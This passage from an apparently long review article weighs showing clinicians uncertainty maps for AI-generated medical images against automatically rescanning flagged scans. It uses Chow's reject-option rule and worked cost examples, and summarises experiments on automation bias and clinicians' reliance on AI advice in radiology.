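The radiologists in the experiment did not update their beliefs this well. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing the predictions did not improve their readings on average. Readings improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. This is a concern for uncertainty displays, which matter most in uncertain cases. However, these displays show doubt about an image, not the odds of a disease, so they may not cause the same harm.

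Clinicians are also responsible for the decision, which is a good reason to tell them about known doubts. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician rather than work alone. But a safeguard that repeats a doubtful scan does not make a diagnosis, and the clinician still interprets the result.

### The case for automatic action

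Clinicians often cannot verify a warning by looking at the image. If a radiologist is warned about a false lesion that looks real, they will see what appears to be a real lesion and may reasonably conclude that the warning was wrong. Automatic rescanning does not depend on the radiologist judging whether the warning is right.

People also find probabilities hard to interpret. To use a warning well, a clinician has to combine how common harmful errors are with how often the detector misses them and how often it raises a false alarm. If 2% of scans contain a harmful error, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of faulty scans and 90% of sound ones, about five of every six flags are false alarms, which few people would guess from the 90% figure.

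A more practical advantage of an automatic check is that it can run while the patient is still in the scanner, when repeating the scan takes minutes. A radiologist may not read the scan until hours later, and repeating it then means calling the patient back. Clinicians also see the check only when it finds a problem, so it disrupts their work less than an uncertainty map beside every image.

Supporters of display can reply that an automatic threshold is also a human judgement, made in advance by someone who has not seen the patient. It may block a scan whose flaw is irrelevant, and repeating the scan may prolong a small child's anaesthetic or delay treatment for a stroke. A safeguard will also act on a wrong uncertainty estimate, whereas a clinician who has an earlier scan might notice the mistake.

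### When the error is in the evidence

Most research on how clinicians use AI is about advice, such as software telling a doctor that an X-ray likely shows a fracture. If the advice is wrong, the X-ray is still accurate, so a careful reader can find the mistake by checking the image. When AI generates the image, the mistake is in the image itself, and looking harder at a false lesion does not reveal that it is false. The clinician needs an independent source to check it against, such as another sequence, an earlier scan or the patient's symptoms, and sometimes none is available.

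Even with ordinary advice, people are poor at judging how independent two pieces of evidence are. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the AI's prediction with their own reading as

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if not. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to the reader's own information. The radiologists had a *d* close to 1 but a *b* below 1, so they gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

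Ignoring this overlap is more damaging than giving the AI too little weight. If the radiologists had only underweighted the AI, they would still have benefited from it, because their beliefs would have moved in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move beliefs too far or even in the wrong direction.

Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of a tumour at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and the AI's prediction would multiply those odds by 4 if it were independent of that reading. The odds would then rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI has only picked up what the radiologist already saw, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, and raising them would count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect, and examines how the overlap between human and AI information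 affects whether AI improves or impairs human decisions.

An AI-generated image and its uncertainty map can rest on almost the same evidence. If a cyst leaves no trace in the measurements, a network may produce an image without the cyst and a map that shows no uncertainty there. A radiologist who treats the clean image and the reassuring map as independent signs of health counts the same evidence twice. A safeguard that relies on the map would also pass the scan, so this problem is not a reason to prefer automation. Both approaches work better if the uncertainty estimate uses information that the radiologist cannot see in the final image, such as disagreement between several reconstructions.

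### Clinicians who reject correct advice

Display also fails if clinicians see a correct warning but do not act on it. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulated studies in which more than 300 medical professionals assessed knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy recordings. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then gave a final answer. In most of the studies, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

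Cabitza and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which a clinician gives up a correct answer because of wrong advice, from disuse, in which a clinician keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice. Disuse was more common. Clinicians who were right usually kept their answer when the advice was wrong. But when the advice was right and they were wrong, they kept their mistake 1.75 times as often as they corrected it according to the paper's text, or twice as often according to its table. In the spinal X-ray study, however, they corrected more mistakes than they kept. Overall, clinicians changed their answer in only 28% of disagreements with the AI.

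AI advice still improved average accuracy, by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the pooled results. Only 28% of cases counted as appropriate reliance, but that sounds worse than it is. When the clinician and the AI are both right, a case counts only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a clinician who was already certain and stayed certain lowers the score.

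These studies may overstate how often radiologists would ignore a warning about an image. Writing down an answer first probably makes people more attached to it, and a radiologist could see the warning before forming an opinion. Automation bias can also be stronger in other settings. But AI has already shaped what the reader of an AI-generated image sees at first look. If the image contains a convincing false lesion, the reader starts out confident and wrong, which is when the clinicians studied most often rejected good advice.

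### When to withhold an image

Whoever decides whether to withhold an image can use a rule that Chow set out for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule in a general form, in which a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining.

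For an image, let *p* be the probability that it contains a harmful error. Using the image then costs *p* × (cost of a missed error) on average, so Chow's rule is to withhold it when

*p* > (cost of withholding) / (cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is as bad as 50 unnecessary rescans, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

This version assumes that withholding the image removes the risk, but whether it does depends on what happens next. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. An ambiguous MRI scan calls for more measurements, while a patient with anatomy unlike any in the training data may need a reconstruction method that does not rely on training.

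The distinction between novelty and ambiguity also affects where developers place the check. They can add a filter in front of an existing model without changing it, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that such filters typically detect only novelty. A safeguard usually needs the model's output to detect ambiguity.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case falls on, not its exact probability. With a threshold of 2%, a scan with a 10% risk and one with a 60% risk are handled the same way. Errors in the estimates matter when they put scans on the wrong side. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. In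 imaging, that could mean different thresholds for different body parts or types of lesion.

It is harder to decide how much weight to give a missed error. Franc and colleagues note that the harm from an error and the burden of withholding a case may be measured in different units. Here, a repeat scan takes up scanner time, while a missed error could mean a missed tumour. A hospital can avoid comparing the two directly by limiting either the error rate among the images it releases or the share of scans it repeats. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which withholds cases above a certain level of risk. A hospital that can repeat 5% of its scans should therefore repeat the riskiest 5%. Choosing either limit still implicitly weighs missed errors against repeat scans, even if nobody has stated the weighting.

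### Rescans against missed errors

An example with invented numbers shows when each approach is better. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans contain a harmful error. A detector flags 90% of the faulty scans (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 18 of the 20 faulty scans and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so 18 of its 116 flags are correct.

With automatic rescanning, the hospital repeats all 116 flagged scans and misses 2 errors. If readers see the flags instead and order a rescan for 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, they order only about 40 rescans. They catch 10.8 errors and leave 9.2, including the 2 that the detector missed.

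Automatic rescanning therefore prevents 7.2 more errors than display but requires 75.8 more rescans, or about 10.5 for each additional error prevented. It is the better choice if a missed error is worse than 10.5 rescans. The hospital could also ignore the detector, which would mean no rescans and 20 missed errors. Compared with that, display requires 3.7 rescans for each error it prevents. Display is therefore the best of the three options when a missed error is worse than 3.7 rescans but not as bad as 10.5.

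In general, if there are *T* true flags and *F* false ones, and readers act on a share *a* of the true flags and a share *f* of the false ones, these limits are

lower limit = 1 + *fF* / (*aT*)

upper limit = 1 + (1 − *f*)*F* / ((1 − *a*)*T*)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Errors left: automatic / display | Rescans: automatic / display | Display is best if a missed error costs |
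|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 / 9.2 | 116 / 40 | 3.7 to 10.5 rescans |
| Readers act on 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 2 / 3.8 | 116 / 26 | 1.6 to 50 rescans |
| Readers act on 60% of all flags, true or false | 2 / 9.2 | 116 / 70 | Never |
| Only 2 scans in 1,000 have a harmful error | 0.2 / 0.9 | 102 / 31 | 29 to 98 rescans |
| Specificity is 99% | 2 / 9.2 | 28 / 14 | 1.3 to 2.0 rescans |

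Display is worthwhile only if readers can tell true flags from false ones. When they act on both equally often, display amounts to rescanning a random 60% of the flagged scans, and the hospital would do better to rescan all of them or none. Display is much more useful when readers have other evidence to check a flag against, and in the second row it is the best option over a very wide range of costs.

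When errors are rare, nearly all flags are false, which makes automatic rescanning expensive. If the detector's specificity is 99%, however, most flags are true, and a reader has little to correct.

The example also leaves out some drawbacks of display. If assessing a flag takes as much effort as a tenth of a rescan, the upper limit falls from 10.5 to 8.9. Frequent false alarms may lead readers to ignore true ones. The timing of rescans could matter even more. If calling a patient back costs three times as much as an immediate repeat, the 40 rescans under display cost more than the 116 automatic ones, and display still leaves more errors.

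The detector in the example is probably better than hospitals can expect for small lesions, since current uncertainty maps can miss errors that several models share. A less sensitive detector makes both approaches less safe, because both respond only to errors the detector flags.

### Different thresholds for different uses

Some missed errors do more harm than others, as the radiotherapy example from Barbano and colleagues shows. Suppose a synthetic CT has a 5% probability of an error at the tumour and the same probability of one outside the treatment beams. If missing an error outside the beams is as bad as 2 rescans, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 50%, so that risk alone would not stop the planner from using the image. If missing an error at the tumour is as bad as 100 rescans, the threshold is 1%, so the planner should not use the image.

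The planner may also have an option besides using the image as it is or rejecting it. Barbano and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin around the target according to how reliable the image is. This uses more of the information in the uncertainty estimate than a pass-or-fail decision does, although a larger margin exposes more healthy tissue to radiation.

A safeguard with access to the treatment plan could make some of these distinctions automatically, for instance by ignoring uncertainty outside the beams. But it would need an uncertainty estimate that predicts dose error at the tumour, where Quintero and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two.

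The consequences of withholding an image also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule in which every case can have its own rejection cost. For an outpatient who is still in the scanner, a repeat may take only a few minutes. For a patient with a suspected stroke, the same delay could do more harm than a slightly doubtful image, so the threshold for withholding should be higher. Barbano and colleagues also suggest that emergency and routine care may need different degrees of reliability.

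Software could take some of this from the referral form, but the purpose of a scan can change while someone is reading it. A radiologist who opens a spine scan to look for a slipped disc may notice a mass in the kidney, and uncertainty about the kidney then matters. A threshold based on the original question would not have accounted for that uncertainty, which is a good reason to keep the uncertainty map available even when a safeguard has passed the scan.

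### Blocking the worst and warning about the rest

A hospital can combine display and automatic action by setting two uncertainty thresholds. The system automatically repeats scans above the upper threshold, adds a warning to those between the two, and passes the rest without a warning. Device-safety rules generally give built-in protection priority over warnings.

Suppose that 20 of the 116 flags in the earlier example have very high scores and 12 of these are true, while only 6 of the other 96 are. The system immediately repeats those 20 scans, and readers respond to the other flags as before, acting on 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. This leaves 4.4 errors and takes about 51 rescans. If a missed error is as bad as between about 3 and 27 rescans, the combination is better than automatic rescanning, display or ignoring the detector. With the combination available, display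 alone is never the best choice in this example. But the combination only works if the score ranks true errors well above false alarms. Otherwise, the upper threshold picks flags at random for automatic rescanning.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to automate only extreme cases. It considers ways to combine well-calibrated probability estimates from several people or models into a yes-or-no decision. A strategy is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the worst member of the group only if it always follows the same member, except when another is completely certain. For images, this would mean leaving the decision to the clinician unless the detector is completely certain. No real detector is, and even the top 20 flags in the example include 8 false alarms. But the theorem is about guarantees that hold in every setting, and a hospital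 can measure what works in its own. The theorem also concerns only accuracy, while a hospital may accept many unnecessary rescans to avoid one missed tumour.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested combined designs in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. In the best design, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its prediction, though hiding the prediction made almost no difference. When people made every decision themselves, a three-level "stoplight" signal worked about as well as the full range of probabilities. That is encouraging for simple coloured warnings, although people can use their own knowledge to judge a statement and often have none about a false detail in an image.

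The warnings in the middle are the weak part of a combined design. Uncertain AI predictions added very little in the fact-checking experiment and made the radiologists' readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either a radiologist without AI or the AI alone should decide for most of the X-ray patients. They also find that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the information correctly, so better training might help.

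Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* summarises an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for a similar separation of roles. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar cautioned that general medical AI able to handle routine radiology work was not yet available. A safeguard that only decides whether to repeat a scan needs far less ability.

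Passing the remaining scans without comment is also risky, because radiologists may treat the absence of a flag as proof that a scan has no harmful error. In the example, 2 of the 884 unflagged scans contain such an error, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability of one from 2% to about 0.2%. Radiologists are right to find this reassuring, but it does not rule out an error. *AI and XAI second opinion* discusses a similar danger in diagnosis, called false confirmation, in which an AI agrees with a doctor's mistake. Such errors are very hard to detect because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

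For scans in the middle, a warning would probably be more useful if it came with new evidence as well as a probability. The system could open the unenhanced image beside the generated one, mark the same place on another sequence or retrieve an earlier scan. Readers could then compare the image with something independent, which would give them a better chance of telling true warnings from false ones.

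## Experiments on how wrong AI output misleads clinicians

The benefit of a warning, and the risk of passing an image without one, depend on how clinicians respond to wrong AI output. Researchers have studied this mostly with diagnostic AI. In a typical experiment, doctors read scans with software that suggests a diagnosis or marks suspicious areas, and the researchers deliberately make some of its output wrong. A careful reader can find these mistakes by checking the scan, unlike many false details in a generated image.

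Automation bias can lead clinicians to act on a false alarm, for example by ordering a CT for a tumour that isn't there (an error of commission), or to miss a real tumour because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). An uncertainty warning can cause errors of commission, while a safeguard that passes a bad image without comment can cause errors of omission. Clinicians can also reject correct output.

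### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what appeared to be an AI system. For each mammogram, it showed a category the researchers had chosen on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

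*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

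These figures come from different mammograms, so the gap between them doesn't measure the harm done by wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading. If inexperienced readers would have got, say, 60% of all the mammograms right on their own, then right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40. The experiment can't separate these two effects, or rule out that the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest.

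*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) did include unaided judgments, with 28 pathology experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned previously correct judgments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The 7% is not directly comparable with the mammography figures, because it counts only correct judgments that the experts gave up.

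### Acting on false alarms

In another experiment, in Rhode Island, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists did the first reading unaided and the other three with different versions of a sham AI that labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". The labels were wrong for 12 X-rays, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers. One radiologist suspected what the experiment was about, so the results cover the other five.

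On the eight X-rays with false alarms, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT 51.4% of the time without AI and 86.0% of the time with the basic version of the AI. The high rate without AI suggests that these X-rays were already hard to judge. A false alarm may influence an unsure reader more than one who is sure the patient is healthy.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used commercial software that looks for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine readers assessed 20 MRI examinations twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software produced at least one false alarm on ten of the examinations and only correct findings on the other ten.

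The three least experienced readers were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology. Where the software had raised a false alarm, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without it, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software and 9 times without it. Three board-certified radiologists changed less, going from 18 certain readings to 14 with the software, and three experienced neuroradiologists had 19 either way. But the software also helped the residents find all of the real aneurysms, compared with 69% without it.

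The very experienced mammogram readers, by contrast, were still vulnerable to wrong suggestions. The difference could be chance, since there were only three neuroradiologists. The false aneurysms may also have been easier to check. They were loops in a vessel, small branches or the funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins, and a specialist can recognise these by following the artery through the scan. Assigning a BI-RADS category is more of a judgment call. If ease of checking explains the difference, experience will help less with generated images, because a false lesion in one may have no telltale shape.

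Training may not fully protect clinicians either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the course reduced the effect.

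Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, so this worry may be justified. In Rhode Island, the radiologists recommended unnecessary CTs slightly less often when they believed the AI's result would be deleted from the patient's file (80.5%) than when they believed it would be kept (86.0%).

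AI output can also change how doctors manage a patient without changing how they read the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When the estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to match the estimate in 19.4% of cases. A warning that an image is doubtful could similarly lead a radiologist to order a repeat scan mainly because the warning is on record. Showing uncertainty to clinicians would then be more like automatic rescanning, but slower.

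### Missing what the software did not flag

The Rhode Island experiment also tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. On the four X-rays where the AI labelled a cancer "normal", the radiologists failed to recommend a CT in 2.7% of readings without AI and 33.0% with the basic version. The low rate without AI shows that the cancers were clearly visible to these radiologists. Both percentages are estimates from a statistical model and rest on only 20 readings per version (four X-rays and five radiologists), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

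A mammography experiment from Nottingham, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested whether readers are falsely reassured when AI software doesn't mark a cancer. Ten readers from England's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial product, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many of the product's mistakes: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases with false alarms.

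Median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without AI (ten cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six). False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in Rhode Island. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those healthy cases without AI and 39% with it, even though the software had marked something suspicious.

The improvement might be due to the suspicion scores that the product shows beside its marks, because a low score may have reassured readers who were already worried about an area. The product marks any area that scores at least 10 out of 100, so even a marked area can have a low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm in this case without AI, but only two did with it.

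Both results could also have occurred because the readers were simply less willing to call women back in the second round, which would have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The eye tracking suggests that this was not the whole explanation. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' eyes paused on the image less often than before, at 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The difference is small, but Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that viewing behaviour changed only when the AI was wrong.

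AI can redirect readers' attention even when it improves their accuracy. A Dutch team led by Jessie Gommers tracked readers' eyes on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that overall accuracy was higher with AI. Readers also spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the flags are right but makes an unflagged cancer easier to miss.

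### What this means for a safeguard that stays quiet

A safeguard for generated images would pass most scans, and the absence of a warning could reassure readers in the same way. Omitting an explicit "image checked" label might not prevent this, because the Nottingham readers also missed more cancers when the software merely left them unmarked.

Whether the safeguard still does more good than harm depends on how many errors readers would have found without it. Suppose that they notice a share *u* of image errors on their own, but only a share *w* once a safeguard has passed the image. If the safeguard catches a share *s*, then nobody catches (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*) of the errors, compared with 1 − *u* if there is no safeguard. The safeguard reduces the number of missed errors only if

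*s* > (*u* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

With the Nottingham figures, *u* is 0.71 and *w* is 0.39, so the safeguard would have to catch more than 52% of errors to break even. If readers noticed only 10% of errors on their own and 5% after a pass, it would need to catch just over 5%.

Generated images could be closer to the second example, because readers could hardly ever see the errors anyway and so have little vigilance to lose. The first example may apply when readers can check another source. If a lesion has vanished from an accelerated scan but is visible on another sequence, a careful radiologist would normally notice it, but one reassured by the safeguard might not open the other sequence. A weak safeguard could therefore increase missed errors in the cases where human checking works best.

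Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms, but without increasing the number of marks. A vendor that can only adjust the threshold cannot do both, because lowering it adds marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. A safeguard that repeats scans has the same trade-off, except that its false alarms take up scanner time instead of reading time.

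### Boxes and heatmaps

An uncertainty map warns clinicians that part of an image may be unreliable and shows them where. Diagnostic AI often marks locations too, by drawing a box around a finding or colouring the areas that most influenced its result. These marks are meant to help clinicians check the right place and notice when the AI is wrong.

A team led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood tested how AI advice affects diagnosis with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. The AI explained its advice either with a box on the X-ray or with similar images from earlier patients. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that when the advice was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When the advice was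 wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, a difference that could be due to chance.

So the boxes helped physicians use good advice but not recognise bad advice. They also made physicians agree or disagree with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. This is discouraging for uncertainty maps, although a map that highlights doubt may encourage more checking than a box that highlights a diagnosis.

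A study from Milan had a better result with heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and a heatmap. The researchers had changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

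The experiment's design may have favored the heatmaps. The researchers altered the AI's recommendation after it was produced, so a heatmap based on the original result could have exposed the mistake by contradicting the altered advice. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and is less likely to contradict the advice. An uncertainty map has the same limitation if it shares the image's blind spots. The radiologists also used the heatmaps last, after they had seen every mammogram twice.

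The Rhode Island experiment has a similar weakness. One version of its AI drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it labelled "abnormal", and with this version radiologists missed the cancers 20.7% of the time instead of 33.0%. However, the four cancers in question had no box, because the AI had labelled them "normal". The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. This is plausible, but the version with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

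### Rejecting good advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found that doctors rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. In the experiment, 223 dermatologists judged 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which 5 of its 24 ratings were wrong.

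The important cases are those in which either the dermatologist or the AI was right at first, but not both.

| Dermatologist's first answer | AI advice | Final answer wrong | Final answer right | Share who ended up agreeing with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,245 | 139 | 10% |
| Right | Wrong | 82 | 487 | 14% |

The dermatologists corrected only 10% of their mistakes when the AI was right and kept 86% of their correct answers when it was wrong. Together, these figures suggest that they rarely changed their minds, so the 86% is not necessarily a sign of good judgment. Their average accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point, to 65%, when always following the AI would have given 79%.

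Wrong advice may have succeeded more often than right advice because of the scoring. Ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for every lesion, so a dermatologist who moved from 35 to 45 on a benign lesion after wrong advice lost a right answer, while one who rated a malignant lesion 35 had to move above 60 to gain one. When the researchers measured how far the ratings moved, the dermatologists had moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The 10% therefore understates the AI's influence, though not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

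Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at keeping their own correct answers. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less and showed the opposite pattern. More trust would therefore not necessarily have solved the problem, and a display that only makes clinicians trust its warnings more could have the same drawback.

Cabitza and colleagues found the same reluctance in clinicians who also answered before seeing the AI's opinion, but the Milan study suggests that answering first does not fully explain it. Its radiologists gave up a correct first answer for altered advice in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed such advice when they saw it before answering. The altered advice was off by only one category, so it may have seemed more believable than an AI rating at the opposite end of a scale.

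People may also treat a machine's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers reviewed a first opinion from a person or an AI. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion had come from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. But doctors are not always more sceptical of machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

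### Simulated AI and real patients

These experiments show that wrong output can mislead clinicians, but not how often it does in hospitals. Many used simulated AI, and all included far more mistakes than a clinical product should make. The AI was wrong on 13% of the Rhode Island X-rays and on nearly half of the Nottingham mammograms. The readers' decisions also had no consequences for patients.

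This could make the effects look either larger or smaller than they are in practice. A reader who sees many mistakes may become suspicious, while one whose software has been right for months may stop checking. The Rhode Island researchers thought their setting had probably weakened the effects. But a radiologist with a real patient has more reason to be careful, and usually has a medical history and earlier scans to consult.

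The harm from wrong output also has to be weighed against the benefit of correct output. Sánchez points to a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The AI surely misled some radiologists in that trial too, but its help outweighed the harm. A safeguard for generated images would need a similar trial, because a high rate of errors in a laboratory experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit in practice.

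There is also evidence from real screening that radiologists ignore AI advice. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, AI read mammograms alongside radiologists. When either flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by AI. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by a radiologist.

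Radiologists recalled 46 of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, and about ten of those recalled had cancer, compared with 142 recalls and about five cancers for every 1,000 women flagged only by a radiologist. The radiologists probably chose the most suspicious of the AI's flags, so the cancer rate among the women they did not recall would have been below 22%. Even so, the difference suggests that they required stronger evidence to act on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' warning that this behaviour may reduce the benefit of AI in screening and lead trials to underestimate that benefit.

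## Experiments on showing uncertainty to clinicians

In most of the experiments on wrong AI output, clinicians could not see the AI's uncertainty for each case. An uncertainty display should help them check doubtful output carefully and spend less time on the rest. Researchers have tested such displays in a few small experiments, with AI contours, diagnoses or predictions rather than generated images.

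These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: trust (how reliable clinicians say the AI is), speed, agreement (how often clinicians accept the AI's output), and how many of their decisions are correct. A display can increase trust, speed, and agreement and still harm patients, because clinicians may accept wrong output faster and with more confidence.

### Little evidence from generated images

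There is little evidence on how radiologists use uncertainty maps for generated images. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) note that models for synthesising contrast-enhanced scans are often never evaluated by expert readers, so they tested theirs with radiologists. A breast MRI usually requires an injection of a gadolinium-based contrast agent, which makes tumours easier to see. Their model uses an image taken before the injection to predict how the breast would look at any chosen time after it. This could help patients for whom gadolinium is risky, such as pregnant women and people with kidney failure.

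Four breast radiologists assessed 40 cases. In 70% of them, the synthetic images contained enough information to support the same management decisions as the real ones.

In the other 30% of cases, the synthetic images were not good enough, and an uncertainty map could help most there. A useful map would make radiologists more cautious about these images without lowering their confidence in the rest. The 70% figure describes only the images, so it does not show whether a map would do this.

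Evidence may be scarce because some researchers doubt that radiologists would use uncertainty maps. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, says a radiologist is unlikely to look at both a reconstruction and its uncertainty map. It suggests passing the uncertainty to the next processing step instead, as Barbano and colleagues do.

### Fewer corrections where uncertainty is low

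The most detailed evidence on uncertainty maps comes from radiotherapy planning, where an oncologist outlines the tissue to treat and the organs to protect. AI can draw these contours on an MRI scan for the oncologist to correct. The scan itself is real, so the oncologist can check the contours against it.

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty maps for this task in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*. They used scans from 434 prostate cancer patients to train ten versions of a model for the prostate and ten for the rectum. Each version estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a voxel belongs to the organ. The voxel's uncertainty is the standard deviation of the ten values, which is zero where all the versions agree and about 0.5 where half of them give 0 and half give 1. The map showed uncertainty on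 a scale from blue to red, and the oncologists could choose how strongly to blend it with the scan.

Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience corrected the AI contours for 35 other patients without the map. At least four weeks later, they started again from the same AI contours, this time with the map. They also rated each contour and their confidence in their final decisions.

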